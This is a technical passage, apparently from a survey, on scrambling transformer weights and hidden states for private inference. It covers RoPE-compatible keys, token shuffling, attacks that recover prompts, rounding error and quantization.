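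An earlier defence, KV-Shield, applies the same permutation to the outputs of W_Q, W_K and W_V and undoes it after attention. Luo and colleagues report that KV-Shield does not work with RoPE because the shuffling disrupts relative positions. The commutation result confirms this for queries and attention keys whenever the permutation comes before RoPE. Permuting the values inside a head would still keep the computation exact.

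A matrix applied after RoPE does not have to commute with it, since (qR_mA)(kR_nA⁻ᵀ)ᵀ = qR_(m−n)kᵀ for any invertible A. But the multiplication has to be done for every token, either by an untrusted server, which would need A, or by trusted hardware, which would have to spend time on it.

Luo and colleagues' defence, KV-Cloak, avoids the extra work by fusing the matrix into W_Q and W_K in advance. They show that this is possible only if the matrix commutes with RoPE, and they derive the same result, an angle and a scale for each pair. (They pair feature j with feature j + d_k/2 instead of its neighbour, so the entries of their matrices are arranged differently.) In their experiments they draw the secret matrices from the orthogonal group, so the matrices for the attention keys can vary only in their angles.

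As the theory predicts, the fused model is about as accurate as the original. On six models that use RoPE, KV-Cloak left scores on the MMLU exam questions unchanged to three decimal places and changed scores on SQuAD, a reading comprehension test, by at most 0.006. With fusion, KV-Cloak added 15 milliseconds per gigabyte of cache, compared with about 3,000 for standard AES encryption.

Besides using the commuting matrix M, KV-Cloak adds a mask and reorders the tokens in each block of the cache. An operator who obtained the fused weights could easily solve for M, because W_K and W_KM together give a system of linear equations for it. In scrambled inference the operator has the altered weights, so the secret key on the residual stream must also disguise them.

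### AloePri's approximate shuffle

AloePri rotates each pair by a random angle and scales it by a random factor, with the inverse factor on the attention keys, and these changes are exact. It then shuffles neighbouring pairs, which is only approximate because the server's frequency table is not shuffled to match. Lin and colleagues found that shuffling within small windows has little effect on accuracy, especially among the later pairs.

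For a head size of 128, each pair turns about 13% more slowly than the one before it. Suppose a query and an attention key are both (1, 0) in one pair and zero elsewhere. If they are in the first pair, the correct score at a distance of 5 tokens is 0.28, but moving both to the second pair gives −0.37. Among the slowest pairs, such a move makes little difference even at a distance of 1,000 tokens, where the score is 0.991 in pair 63 and 0.993 in pair 64. AloePri therefore draws windows of random size, up to eight pairs by default, and makes large windows more likely where the frequencies are close together.

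The printed algorithm multiplies the query weights by the shuffle Z and the key weights by Zᵀ, which is probably a misprint. With those weights, the scores would contain ZZ instead of ZZᵀ = I, so they would be wrong even at distance 0 unless the shuffle is its own inverse. The accompanying text describes shuffling queries and attention keys together, which requires multiplying both sets of weights by Z.

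### Normalized queries and attention keys

Some recent models, including Qwen3, apply RMSNorm to the queries and attention keys of each head before RoPE. RMSNorm allows only rotations and an overall scale, and it removes the scale. RoPE's condition then limits the rotations to one angle per pair of coordinates, or 64 angles for a head size of 128. A separate scale for each pair no longer works, because it would change the lengths of different queries by different factors.

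The gain after this RMSNorm causes a further problem. RoPE follows immediately, so there is no weight matrix into which the client could fold the gain. Let G be the diagonal matrix of gains (g₁, g₂) for one pair, G′ the server's version of it and O the rotation of the normalized pair. The result must equal the original under some scaled rotation C that commutes with RoPE:

OG′ = GC, so O = GCG′⁻¹.

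The columns of O must be perpendicular. If C turns the pair by α, this requires

(g₁² − g₂²) sin α cos α = 0.

If the two gains have the same size, every angle α works. Otherwise α must be a multiple of 90°. The same condition applies to the gains for the attention keys.

When the client rotates a pair by 90°, it also swaps the pair's two gains. Suppose the normalized pair is (1, 1) and the gain is (1, 2), so the correct result is (1, 2). Rotating (1, 1) by 90° gives (−1, 1), and applying the swapped gain (2, 1) gives (−2, 1), which is (1, 2) rotated by 90°. But an operator who knows the original gains can see that the client swapped them. The only secret left is one bit per pair, which records whether the client also reversed both signs. Replacing the gains with a 2 × 2 matrix for each pair would allow other angles, but the operator could work them out from the matrix, just as they could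 work out a rotation of the stream from QᵀΓQ.

Retraining the model with the same gain for both features of each pair avoids this, though gains can still differ between pairs. AloePri's attention algorithm draws arbitrary angles and scales, so it would be inexact on a model with unequal gains even without the shuffle.

### Attention scores stay visible

With any of the exact matrix keys, the server computes the same table of attention scores for each head as the original model, and only the order of the heads can be secret. Yukhimchuk and colleagues include the scores in their list of what the operator of a ConjFormer server can see.

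*Architecture Before the Formula* notes that adding the same number to all of a query's scores leaves its attention weights unchanged after the softmax. In a model without RoPE, the client could use this to add a secret row c to every attention key, which shifts all the scores of a query q by the inner product of q and c. With RoPE this fails, because the shift would depend on the distance between query and key. In either case the operator still sees the attention weights.

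Lin and colleagues tested versions of AloePri with more and more of its protections switched on, using an attack that reconstructs tokens from a model's internal states. With only noise on the embeddings, the attack recovered 40% of tokens from the hidden states and 87.14% from the attention scores. Adding the key matrices reduced recovery from the hidden states to 0.82%, but recovery from the attention scores stayed at 87.14%.

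The attack recovered no tokens from the attention scores once Lin and colleagues also reordered the heads and shuffled the RoPE pairs. They added both measures at once, so the experiment doesn't show which one stopped the attack. Reordering the heads doesn't change the scores within each head, and shuffling the pairs probably changes them only modestly, since the model remains accurate. An attacker who first worked out the order of the heads might still recover many of the tokens.

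## Shuffling the order of tokens

Every key so far has multiplied the hidden states on the right, which changes each token's features. A token permutation T multiplies them on the left, which changes the order of the sequence. It also reorders the table of attention scores, which the feature keys leave visible to the server. Whether the server still gets the right answer depends on which steps of the model use a token's position.

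### Attention without positions

Take an attention head with no mask and no positional encoding, and let L be its table of scaled scores, NW_Q(NW_K)ᵀ/√d_k. If the rows of N arrive in a new order, the scores become

TNW_Q(TNW_K)ᵀ/√d_k = TLTᵀ,

which reorders the rows and the columns in the same way. The softmax treats each row separately, so it doesn't matter whether the rows change places before or after it. Within a row, it divides the exponential of each score by the sum of all the exponentials, and a sum does not depend on order. Therefore

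softmax(TLTᵀ) = T softmax(L)Tᵀ.

The values arrive as TNW_V, and Tᵀ cancels T:

T softmax(L)Tᵀ · TNW_VW_O = T · softmax(L)NW_VW_O.

For example, suppose two tokens have one feature each, with states 0 and 1, and every model weight is 1. The first token's scores are (0, 0), so it attends equally to both tokens and its output is 0.5. The second token's scores are (0, 1), so its attention weights are (0.27, 0.73) and its output is 0.73. If the client swaps the tokens, the server returns 0.73 and 0.5, the same outputs in the new order.

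In the other steps, linear layers, normalization and activations compute each output row from the corresponding input row, and the residual connection adds matching rows. Each block therefore preserves the order of its input rows, so f(TX) = Tf(X) holds for the whole stack, as Xu and colleagues prove for transformer encoders.

A token shuffle T commutes with the transformer in the strict sense, because the weights don't change. The client can therefore draw a new T for every prompt without uploading new weights, which a new feature key would require. But a shuffle does not hide the weights of a private model. The client can also combine T with a feature key U, since (TX)U = T(XU).

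Permutations are the only token transforms that work this way. Suppose one row of the scrambled table were x₁ + x₂, a mixture of two tokens. Doubling x₁ changes the direction of the mixture, both before and after normalization. But normalization maps x₁ and 2x₁ to practically the same state, so no fixed mixture of the two normalized tokens can match the normalized row in both cases. Rescaling a single row also fails, because normalization removes the scale, and the block's output then has the wrong scale for the row the server adds it to. GELO does mix tokens, but it relies on trusted hardware to undo the mixing before steps like normalization.

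### Positions that the client adds

A transformer without a mask or positional encoding is of little use for language. *Breaking Symmetry When Training Transformers* (2024) gives the example of the sums 123+456= and 321+546=, which contain the same characters in different orders. The model must predict the same thing after both equals signs, although the answers are 579 and 867. More generally, *On the Geometry of Positional Encodings in Transformers* (2026) states that such a model cannot solve any task that requires treating a sequence differently from its reorderings.

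Designers therefore add positional encodings, which the textbook *Alice's Adventures in a Differentiable Wonderland* (2024) presents as the remedy for an equivariance that is unwanted in a language model. Whether a model with positional encodings can still run on shuffled tokens depends on who applies the encoding and when.

With absolute encodings, the model adds a fixed vector for position 1 to the first token's embedding, another for position 2 to the second, and so on. Let E_tok hold the embeddings and E_pos the position vectors. If the client adds them first and then shuffles, the server receives

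T(E_tok + E_pos) = TX,

and an unmasked encoder returns Tf(X), from which the client recovers f(X). Each row carries its own position, so the server does not need to know where the row belongs. If the server adds the position vectors after the shuffle, it computes TE_tok + E_pos and gives most tokens the wrong position. The model as a whole is sensitive to word order, but the part after the addition still commutes with T. Xu and colleagues make the same point about their own scheme.

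Shuffling is weak because the operator can also read each token's position from its row. BERT, an unmasked encoder, has 30,522 vocabulary items and 512 positions, so there are about 15.6 million possible sums. An operator with the public tables can compute them all and look up each row to find its word and position.

More generally, the output of an unmasked encoder depends only on which rows it receives, except that the order of the input rows sets the order of the output rows. If the right answer depends on word order, the rows themselves must contain the order information it requires, so a shuffle alone cannot remove that information. The client could use a feature key to make it harder to read, but the secrecy would then come from the feature key.

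### Positions that the server applies

In every attention layer, RoPE rotates queries and attention keys by an angle proportional to position. The client cannot apply this rotation in advance, because the server computes the queries and attention keys. The client also cannot build it into the weights, because they are the same for every row.

Suppose T puts the second token first, the third second and the first last. The server needs the list (2, 3, 1) to rotate each row correctly, and that list is the secret permutation. RoPE depends only on differences in position, so the client could send (102, 103, 101) instead, but this reveals the order just as clearly.

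A bias that depends on the distance between two tokens has the same problem, because after a shuffle the server needs the distances in the new order:

[0 1 1; 1 0 2; 1 2 0].

The second and third rows are farthest apart, so they hold the two ends of the text, and the first row holds the middle. In a longer text, the distances from one end give every other position. The table does not show which end comes first, but there are only two orders to try.

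### Experiments with images

Vision transformers satisfy the conditions for an exact shuffle. They treat each patch of an image as a token, add absolute position vectors and use no mask.

Xu and colleagues tested the property in 2023. A vision transformer fine-tuned on CIFAR-10 classified 97.65% of test images correctly, with or without shuffled patches. A second model, which labels every region of a photograph, also scored the same to two decimal places with and without shuffling.

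They also proved that shuffling leaves training unchanged. If a linear layer receives X and the gradient at its output is G, the gradient of its weights is XᵀG. Shuffling with a permutation matrix T gives (TX)ᵀ(TG) = XᵀTᵀTG = XᵀG, because TᵀT = I. In practice, the vision model reached 97.75% when trained normally and 97.73% when trained on shuffled patches. A small BERT model reached 76.4% when trained normally and 76.5% with shuffling.

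Their main application was split learning, in which a client trains a model with a server's help. The client kept the images, labels, embedding layer and output head, while the server ran the transformer in between. The model was trained to predict which of 40 attributes were present in photographs of celebrities. The client shuffled the 197 tokens of each image (196 patches and a summary token), drawing a new permutation for every batch.

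The simulated attacker trained a network to rebuild images from the protected features. Xu and colleagues measured the results by structural similarity (SSIM), which is 1 for identical images, and tested shuffling as an addition to three existing defences:

| Defence | Accuracy | SSIM of rebuilt images |
|---|---|---|
| None | 91.9% | 0.645 |
| Gaussian noise | 88.8% | 0.457 |
| Gaussian noise and shuffling | 88.8% | 0.167 |
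| Low-pass filter | 90.1% | 0.450 |
| Low-pass filter and shuffling | 90.2% | 0.110 |
| Earlier patch-shuffling method | 90.8% | 0.148 |
| Earlier method and new shuffling | 91.1% | 0.143 |

An image-reconstruction network normally relies on each patch being in a fixed place, so its failure on shuffled patches doesn't show that the information is gone. Although shuffling seemed to add a great deal of privacy without reducing accuracy, the privacy gain may be smaller.

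*DRAG* (Lei, Chen and Chen, 2025), a study of attacks that rebuild images from hidden states, reports that vision transformers' insensitivity to token order significantly affects how well such attacks work.

Leggio, Rossolini and Biondi (2026), in *Position Matters*, designed an attack that first recovers the order of the patches. In their setup, the client runs the first few blocks of a vision transformer with 196 patches, then shuffles the tokens. An ordinary decoder reached an average SSIM of 0.700 on patches in the right order and 0.246 on shuffled ones. They then trained a small transformer to predict each token's position, put the tokens back in order and ran the same kind of decoder. At several split points, the reconstructed images were about as good as those from unshuffled patches. A simple linear predictor of position was almost perfect in the early layers but much worse in deep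 ones.

Given these results, the low SSIM scores of 2023 probably overstated the protection. The results are not conclusive for the combined defences, because Leggio and colleagues did not test shuffling together with noise or a filter.

Their own defence removes the position vectors and retrains the client's blocks, one at a time, so that the unchanged server model can still use their features. On the standard vision transformer, this kept the attacker's SSIM below 0.4, with a classification accuracy of 78.3% to 81.4% depending on the split point. The attacker could presumably still recover part of the layout from the patches themselves, as in a jigsaw puzzle. Training the client's blocks to defeat a position predictor lowered the SSIM to 0.21–0.29, but also lowered accuracy to 68–72%. A classifier can often recognize an object without information about where each patch belongs, but a language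 model depends much more on word order.

### The causal mask

Text generators usually have a causal mask, which prevents each token from attending to later ones. The mask breaks the symmetry even if the model has no positional encoding. *Transformer Dissection* (2019) proved this and pointed out that earlier discussions of order had left out the mask.

The two tokens from the first example show this. In the order 0, 1, the first token attends only to itself and its output is 0, while the second attends to both and its output is 0.73. In the order 1, 0, the token in state 1 attends only to itself and its output is 1, while the token in state 0 attends to both and its output is 0.5. No reordering can turn (1, 0.5) into (0, 0.73).

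The mask even lets a model compute each token's position. Suppose a marker is 1 on the first token and 0 on all others, and a head attends equally to every token the mask allows. Its outputs along the sequence are 1, ½, ⅓, ¼ and so on, which identify each position. *Position Information Emerges in Causal Transformers Without Positional Encodings* (2025) notes that researchers have successfully trained causal models with no positional encodings, which would be impossible without the mask.

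The client could try to repair the computation by having the server shuffle the mask as well. *Rethinking Addressing in Language Models via Contexualized Equivariant Positional Encoding* (2025) states that the output of masked attention follows the new order if the tokens, the positional encodings, and the mask's rows and columns are all shuffled in the same way. Yuan and colleagues considered this repair for STIP but rejected it because the mask's structure is public, so the shuffled mask would reveal the permutation.

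With three tokens, the mask that the model adds to the scores is

M = [0 −∞ −∞; 0 0 −∞; 0 0 0],

where 0 allows attention and −∞ forbids it. Let T = [0 1 0; 0 0 1; 1 0 0], which puts the tokens in the order 2, 3, 1. The server then needs

TMTᵀ = [0 −∞ 0; 0 0 0; −∞ −∞ 0].

The operator counts the zeros in each row and gets 2, 3 and 1, which are the tokens' original positions. This works for any length because the k-th token may attend to exactly k tokens.

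Hiding the causal mask from the server would not hide the token order if the server still had the attention weights. Softmax gives a positive weight to every token the mask allows and zero to every token it forbids. The k-th token's row therefore has k nonzero weights, so the server's operator can find each token's position by counting them.

The server can use its ordinary mask M only if the shuffle T leaves it unchanged, so that TMTᵀ = M. For a causal mask, T must be the identity, because every row has a different number of zeros. Other masks allow more shuffles. For example, encoders often fill short inputs with padding tokens and use a mask to prevent any token from attending to them. A shuffle preserves this padding mask if it keeps the padding in the padded places and reorders only the real tokens. Xu and colleagues found that the padding mask in a standard BERT implementation was incompatible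 with their unrestricted shuffles, so they tested a small BERT instead. For GPT-2, which has a causal mask, they used only feature permutations.

Generation also reveals order, because the client or the server adds one token at a time and the operator can order the generated tokens by when they arrived. Resending the whole sequence in a new order at every step wouldn't prevent this if the feature key is fixed, because the old rows would look the same as before and the operator could pick out the new one. The server would also have to recompute all the earlier tokens at each step.

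Stored attention keys and values are an exception. The newest token may attend to everything before it, so its row needs no mask. If q is its query and w its row of attention weights, shuffling the cached tables K and V changes the scores from qKᵀ to qKᵀTᵀ and the weights from w to wTᵀ. The output stays the same:

(wTᵀ)(TV) = wV.

Shuffling the cache works even with RoPE, provided the server rotated the attention keys before storing them. The shuffled cache can hide the token order from someone who reads only the storage, but not from an operator who watched the tokens arrive.

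### How much secrecy a shuffle provides

A prompt of n tokens has at most n! orders. Five tokens have 120 orders and ten have 3,628,800. These are few enough for a computer to try them all and for a language model to pick out the ones that make sense. By comparison, 4,096 feature columns have 4,096! orders, a number with about 13,000 digits, however short the prompt is. Yuan and colleagues give this difference as a reason to permute features instead of tokens.

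Longer prompts soon rule out exhaustive search, since 35 tokens can be ordered in more ways than there are 128-bit encryption keys. *PermLLM* (2024), a private-inference scheme that shuffles each head's attention scores separately, bases part of its security argument on such counts. With h heads and n tokens, it counts h!(n!)^h arrangements, or about 10²⁴⁵ for 32 heads and ten tokens. But *PermLLM* also acknowledges that shuffling preserves the set of numbers, so an adversary with enough computing power could look for inputs that produce the same set. Its protection against this is that the user, not the model's provider, sees the shuffled numbers.

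Counting permutations also overstates the protection when tokens repeat, because swapping two identical rows changes nothing. Without position vectors, "the cat sat on the mat" has 360 distinct orders rather than 6! = 720, if each word is one token.

Yi and colleagues turned this into an attack on KV-Cloak, the cache defence of Luo and colleagues. KV-Cloak shuffles the tokens within each block, and a block of 16 tokens has 16!, or about 21 trillion, possible orders. It also multiplies each block by secret matrices and adds a secret marker to one row so that the rightful user can undo the shuffle. The attacker submits a prompt that repeats a single token, which makes the value rows of a block identical in the first layer. Shuffling then changes only the position of the marker, which has 16 possibilities.

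The attacker needs about 54 blocks on average to see all 16 cases, and a prompt of 2,048 tokens was enough in each of 100 trials. Subtracting one case from another cancels the repeated data and exposes the marker and one of the secret matrices. The known token then gives the other matrix. Because KV-Cloak reuses these secrets, the attacker could unmask other users' blocks too. Yi and colleagues recovered every token in the complete blocks of 3,000 real prompts on all eleven models they tested, but not the order of the tokens within each block.

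Even a perfect shuffle leaves the complete unordered collection of token states visible. If the client draws T uniformly at random and the operator sees only TX, every order of the rows is equally likely, so the operator learns nothing from their arrangement. Without position vectors or a feature key, the states at the embedding layer show which words are in the prompt and how often each occurs.

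Such a list can be revealing. Yi and colleagues used Qwen2.5-0.5B, a small language model, to sort the recovered tokens of 602 prompts. It put 28.6% of tokens in the right place, compared with 7.7% for random order, and got only one prompt completely right. Yet the sorted text was close in meaning to the original, with an average similarity of 0.947 on a scale where identical texts score 1. This measure is lenient, because randomly ordered tokens scored 0.817. The attacker also knew the order of the blocks, which a shuffle of the whole prompt would hide. But a stronger language model would probably sort the tokens better.

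An attacker can sometimes identify a secret without knowing the order of its tokens. In another test, Yi and colleagues hid a password, card number, name or similar item in each of 100 invented requests. The attacker knew the rest of the request and had a list of 100 candidates for the missing item. By comparing each candidate's tokens with the recovered ones, the attacker identified the right candidate in 95 cases. In the other five, the right candidate tied with one other that had the same tokens in a different order.

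## Rounding error and quantized weights

The proofs so far assume real numbers. A computer stores each number with a fixed number of binary digits and rounds after almost every operation, so two algebraically equal formulas can give slightly different results. Language models often run in bfloat16, a 16-bit format with eight significant binary digits. *Same Seed, Different Top Prediction* (2026), a study of the protein-structure model AlphaFold 3, gives the format's largest relative rounding error as 1/256.

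In such a format, the result of a sum depends on the order. Between 256 and 512, bfloat16 holds only even whole numbers. Suppose the computer adds 256, 1 and 1 from left to right. The first step gives 257, halfway between 256 and 258, and the standard rule for ties rounds it to 256. The second 1 disappears in the same way. But if the computer adds the two 1s first, it gets 2, and then 258:

(256 + 1) + 1 = 256, but 256 + (1 + 1) = 258.

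Processors usually keep running totals in 32 bits and round only the result to 16. This makes the errors smaller but does not remove them.

A feature permutation only moves numbers, so it causes no rounding itself. But matrix products, attention scores and the averages inside normalization all sum across features, and the permuted model adds the same numbers in a different order.

A rotation replaces every number with a mixture of numbers that must be rounded again, and the entries of the key must be rounded too. For example, bfloat16 stores 0.6 as 0.6015625 and 0.8 as 0.80078125, so the key Q = [0.6 0.8; −0.8 0.6] becomes a matrix that lengthens every row vector it multiplies by about 0.16%. Multiplying (3, 4) by the stored Q and then by its transpose gives about (3.009, 4.013) instead of (3, 4). The client should therefore compute the keys and the conjugated weights in high precision and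 round only the finished weights.

Keys that stretch vectors can also amplify the server's errors. If a key shrinks vectors in one direction to a hundredth of their length, decoding enlarges any rounding error in that direction a hundredfold. A matrix's condition number is the ratio of its largest stretch to its smallest, which is 1 for a rotation. *Good-Enough LLM Obfuscation (GELO)* (Belikov and Fedotov, 2026) suggests keeping the condition number below 100 for the general matrices that its scheme can use to mix tokens.

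### Measured differences

Yuan and colleagues saw no change in STIP's top predictions over 10,000 samples per model, so the true rate of changes on similar inputs is probably below 0.03%. They also added up the absolute differences between the original and permuted models' predictions:

| Model family | Parameters | Sum of absolute differences |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 124 million to 1.5 billion | 0.021 to 0.051 |
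| LLaMA2 | 7 to 70 billion | 0.009 to 0.012 |
| ViT (images) | 86 to 632 million | 0.0003 |
| BERT | 4 to 336 million | 0.005 to 0.009 |
| LLaVA (images and text) | 13 billion | 0.016 |
| Mixtral | 47 billion | 0.008 |

They attribute the differences to floating-point error, which is plausible, but they don't state the precision, and it is unclear whether "predictions" means scores or probabilities. If it means scores, 0.051 spread over GPT-2's 50,257 vocabulary items averages about a millionth per item. If it means probabilities, about 2.5% of the total probability moved from some tokens to others. The BERT and Mixtral inputs were random data rather than real text.

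Belikov and Fedotov measured the effect of precision directly. They ran LLaMA2-7b on 1,000 samples of web text, with and without GELO's mixing of tokens around the weight multiplications in attention. The last column below is the square root of the mean squared difference that they report:

| Precision | Same top token | Mean squared difference in scores | Typical difference per score |
|---|---|---|---|
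| float32 | 100% | 9.3 × 10⁻¹¹ | 0.00001 |
| float16 | 99.85% | 4.3 × 10⁻⁵ | 0.007 |
| bfloat16 | 98.80% | 1.8 × 10⁻³ | 0.043 |

Both 16-bit formats use the same amount of memory, but float16 has three more significant digits and a smaller range.

Rounding error could change most 100-token answers in bfloat16, although Belikov and Fedotov conclude that it is not meaningful in practice. About one top token in 84 changed in bfloat16. If the changes were independent, only about 30% of 100-token answers would be identical, compared with 86% in float16. After the first changed token, the rest of the answer can differ too.

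Rounding mostly swaps tokens that the model rates almost equally, so these changes are less alarming than they sound. *Greedy Decoding Is Not Precision-Invariant* (2026) examines the effect of running an ordinary model at a different precision. On TinyLlama, which has 1.1 billion parameters, each score typically moved by 0.026. In two model families, a rule based on the gap between the top two tokens predicted correctly on 88–89% of steps whether the top token would change.

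Changing the software has a similar effect. *The Silent Hyperparameter* (2026) reports that log-probabilities differ between inference programs even when the programs choose the same tokens. A scrambled model is therefore close enough if its outputs differ from the original's no more than the original's own outputs differ between systems.

Rescaling inside attention heads can change a model's outputs less. In *Same Function, Different Gradients*, Kim (2026) multiplied each head's queries by a positive factor and divided its attention keys by the same factor. No predictions changed in the classification tests. In the language-model tests, top tokens changed in only one case, a layer of GPT-2-large, where about one in 2,000 changed.

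### Permuting and rotating a grid

Quantization deliberately rounds much more coarsely. It stores each weight as a small integer times a shared scale, which saves memory and allows faster arithmetic. In a common 4-bit version, the integers run from −7 to 7, and the scale is the largest absolute weight divided by 7. For example, the weights (0.7, −0.3, 0.12) have scale 0.1 and become (7, −3, 1), which rounds the last weight from 0.12 to 0.1.

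A permutation only reorders the whole numbers, so the client can permute weights that are already quantized, as long as each number keeps its scale. If each column has its own scale, a column permutation moves the scales along with the columns, and a row permutation leaves them in place.

Permuting columns takes more care when several columns share a scale. Suppose columns 1 and 2 share the scale 0.1, columns 3 and 4 share 0.02, and one row holds the whole numbers (5, −3, 4, 6). The row's weights are then (0.5, −0.3, 0.08, 0.12). If the client swaps columns 2 and 3 but leaves the scales in place, the server reads (0.5, 0.4, −0.06, 0.12) instead of (0.5, 0.08, −0.3, 0.12).

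The client can avoid this by moving whole groups together with their scales and reordering columns only within groups. For 4,096 columns in groups of 128, the number of such permutations has about 6,900 digits, compared with about 13,000 for unrestricted permutations. Alternatively, the client can store a separate scale for every column.

Matrix products have no ordering error if the weights and hidden states are both whole numbers, with one scale per token for the hidden states. A permutation doesn't change that scale, because the largest entry in the row stays the same. The server multiplies and adds the whole numbers without rounding, so the order of addition doesn't matter.

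A general rotation moves quantized weights off the grid. Applying the exact Q above to the whole numbers (5, −3) gives (5.4, 2.2). Rounding these to (5, 2) and rotating back gives (4.6, −2.8), so the second rounding adds a new error.

The only orthogonal matrices Q that map every vector of integers to another vector of integers are permutations combined with sign changes. Multiplying the row vector with a 1 in position i and zeros elsewhere by Q gives row i of Q, so that row must consist of integers. Because Q is orthogonal, their squares add up to 1, so one entry is 1 or −1 and the rest are 0. *Signed-Permutation Coordinate Transport for RMSNorm Transformers* (2026) describes how to apply these signed permutations throughout a model.

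For any other rotation, the client should rotate the full-precision weights and then quantize once. The result is a different approximation from the ordinary quantized model, so the two will not give identical outputs. The useful comparison is how well each approximates the unquantized model.

### QuaRot

Rotating before quantizing can make the approximation better. Hidden states often contain a few outliers, features with much larger values than the rest. Take the state (14, 0.8, 0.4, −0.6). In four bits its scale is 2, and the whole numbers are (7, 0, 0, 0), so the three smaller features vanish. Now rotate it first with the Hadamard matrix

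H = ½ [H₂ H₂; H₂ −H₂], where H₂ is the 2 × 2 block [1 1; 1 −1].

This gives (7.3, 7.1, 7.5, 6.1). Quantizing and rotating back gives about (14.5, 0.5, 0.5, −0.5), which keeps a rough version of every feature.

Ashkboos, Mohtashami and colleagues (2024), in *QuaRot*, built a compression method on this effect. They relied on the computational invariance theorem from SliceGPT, which shares several authors with QuaRot. The method works in two stages:

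1. In full precision, fold the normalization gains into the weights and rotate the residual stream with a Hadamard matrix that has random sign changes. Add further Hadamard rotations inside the blocks.
2. Quantize the weights in advance, with one scale per column, and the hidden states during inference, with one scale per token.

The weights absorb the rotation of the stream, but not all of the inner rotations. The server applies one of these after the MLP's activation function, and the down projection cancels it. The server also rotates the queries and attention keys after RoPE. It has to know the rotations it applies, so they hide nothing from it.

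Ashkboos and colleagues tested the method on LLaMA2. Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts a text, so lower is better:

| Version | 7b | 13b | 70b |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original, 16 bits | 5.47 | 4.88 | 3.32 |
| QuaRot, 8 bits, simple rounding | 5.50 | 4.90 | 3.33 |
| QuaRot, 6 bits, simple rounding | 5.56 | 4.95 | 3.36 |
| QuaRot, 4 bits, simple rounding | 8.37 | 6.09 | 4.14 |
| QuaRot, 4 bits, GPTQ | 6.10 | 5.40 | 3.79 |
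| The same with a random orthogonal matrix | 7.45 | 5.84 | 4.07 |

GPTQ is a rounding method that uses sample text to compensate for errors. SmoothQuant, an earlier method that rescales features instead of rotating them, had a perplexity of 83.12 on the 7b model in four bits.

The last row matters for private inference because a random orthogonal matrix is the natural choice for a secret key. At four bits, a random orthogonal matrix does clearly worse than a Hadamard matrix on the smaller models, probably because its entries vary in size, so it doesn't spread a single outlier evenly as a Hadamard matrix does. Ordinary rounding matters much less. Running the server's extra Hadamard rotations in 16 bits instead of 32 changed the 7b model's perplexity only from 6.10 to 6.08.

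### Permuting before rotating

Later work tries to reduce the computation needed for rotations during inference. One method divides the features into equal blocks and rotates each separately, but this spreads an outlier only within its own block. The same can happen in QuaRot. *Perplexity Ranks Activation Quantisers but Understates What They Remove* (2026) describes a case in which QuaRot's construction rotates the hidden units of an MLP as 19 separate blocks of 512.

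Sanjeet, Colbert and colleagues (2026), in *Pushing the Limits of Block Rotations in Post-Training Quantization*, add a permutation before the block rotation. Each rotated entry is a sum of the block's entries with plus or minus signs, divided by √b, so it cannot exceed the sum of their absolute values divided by √b. Their method, PeRQ, sorts the features by average size and gives each one in turn to the block with the smallest total so far. With sizes 8, 7, 1 and 0 and blocks of two, the original blocks total 15 and 1. PeRQ pairs 8 with 0 and 7 with 1, so both blocks total 8.

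The permutation adds no computation during inference, because the weights on either side of the gated activation absorb it. On a Llama 3 model with one billion parameters, quantized to four bits with blocks of 16, the permutation cut perplexity from 35.8 to 18.2. Perplexity was 16.1 with a full rotation and 11.8 for the unquantized model. With blocks of 128 or more, PeRQ matched the full rotation.

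PeRQ chooses its permutation for accuracy, not secrecy. The bound depends only on which features share a block, so the client can still apply a secret permutation that shuffles the features within each block and reorders the blocks.

### Telling rounding from a wrong derivation

A small gap between two models does not prove that the algebra is right. Suppose the client multiplies the stream by 2Q but forgets to replace RMSNorm's constant ε with 4ε. For a state with root mean square 1 and ε = 0.00001, the normalized state is wrong by about four parts in a million, which is too small to detect in 16-bit arithmetic because of rounding.

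The remedy is to run both models in 64-bit arithmetic, where relative rounding errors are around 10⁻¹⁶, compared with 6 × 10⁻⁸ in 32 bits:

1. Convert the original weights to 64 bits, then draw the keys and compute the altered weights in 64 bits too.
2. Give both models the same random hidden states, scrambled for the altered model, and decode its output.
3. Record the largest difference relative to the size of the output.
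4. Repeat in 32 bits and compare the gaps.

If the derivation is right, the gap should shrink by many orders of magnitude in 64-bit arithmetic; otherwise it levels off at the size of the mistake. The forgotten ε would leave a gap of about 10⁻⁶, and STIP's misprinted rule for SwiGLU would give plainly wrong outputs at every precision. AloePri's deliberate approximations would also leave a gap that higher precision would not remove.

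GELO's results show the expected pattern over a narrower range. From float16 to float32, the rounding unit shrinks by a factor of 8,192 and the typical difference by about 680. The two factors need not match, because 16-bit multiplication often keeps its running totals in 32 bits, which makes its error smaller than if every step were rounded to 16 bits. *Dead-Direction Conditioners* provides a precedent in 64 bits. It trains pairs of models related by a random symmetry and checks that they stay matched. With rotations inside attention heads, they match to within 10⁻¹².

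The inputs should contain several tokens. With only one token, the softmax always returns 1, so even wrong query weights would pass. The gains should also differ between features, since equal gains can hide a failure to fold them into the weights. In principle, one random input is enough for a network built from analytic functions such as SiLU, softmax and RMSNorm with ε. The difference between two such networks is also analytic, so it is either zero everywhere or nonzero at almost every point. ReLU networks need more inputs, because an error in a hidden unit stays invisible while that unit outputs zero.

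Some software undermines the test by running certain steps in lower precision. Ashkboos and colleagues, for instance, keep RMSNorm in 32 bits, as is common. If a 64-bit run includes such a step, the gap cannot reliably fall below about 10⁻⁷, even if the algebra is right.

Steps whose output can jump after a tiny change in input can produce the opposite error, a large gap in a correct model. If two experts have almost equal router scores, a tiny rounding difference can send a token to a different expert. Similarly, quantization can turn a tiny difference into a different whole number when a value is near a rounding boundary, so the test should run before quantization.

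## What remains visible under each transform

A 64-bit test can confirm that a scheme returns the right answer, but the need for an exact answer also limits what the scheme can hide. If the server can normalize a scrambled state or compare two tokens without the key, its operator can use the same calculations to read the text.

### The bounding argument

The limit follows in four steps:

1. The server carries out every operation between the embedding and the output layer itself, without the key.
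2. The client can decode the exact result for every input.
3. The key must therefore belong to the group G of transforms under which all these operations work. On the residual stream of a model with RMSNorm, G contains only rotations, apart from an overall scale.
4. If a quantity I satisfies I(XA) = I(X) for every A in G, the operator can calculate it from the scrambled table XA and so obtain its value for X.

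The conclusion does not depend on how the client picks the key or on how many keys there are, because I has the same value under all of them. (An overall scale s multiplies every length by s, but the ratios between lengths stay visible.)

To hide more, a designer has to either give up one of the first two steps, for instance by using trusted hardware or deliberate errors, or change the model so that G is larger.

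### What a fresh key hides

The operator learns only the invariants of X if the client draws A uniformly at random from G, uses it for no other table, and lets the operator see only XA. To see why, let X′ = XB be another table, with B in G. Scrambling X′ gives X′A = X(BA), and BA is also uniformly distributed, because multiplying every element of a group by B only rearranges the group. Any given result is therefore equally likely whether the client started from X or X′, so seeing it doesn't change the operator's relative odds of the two tables.

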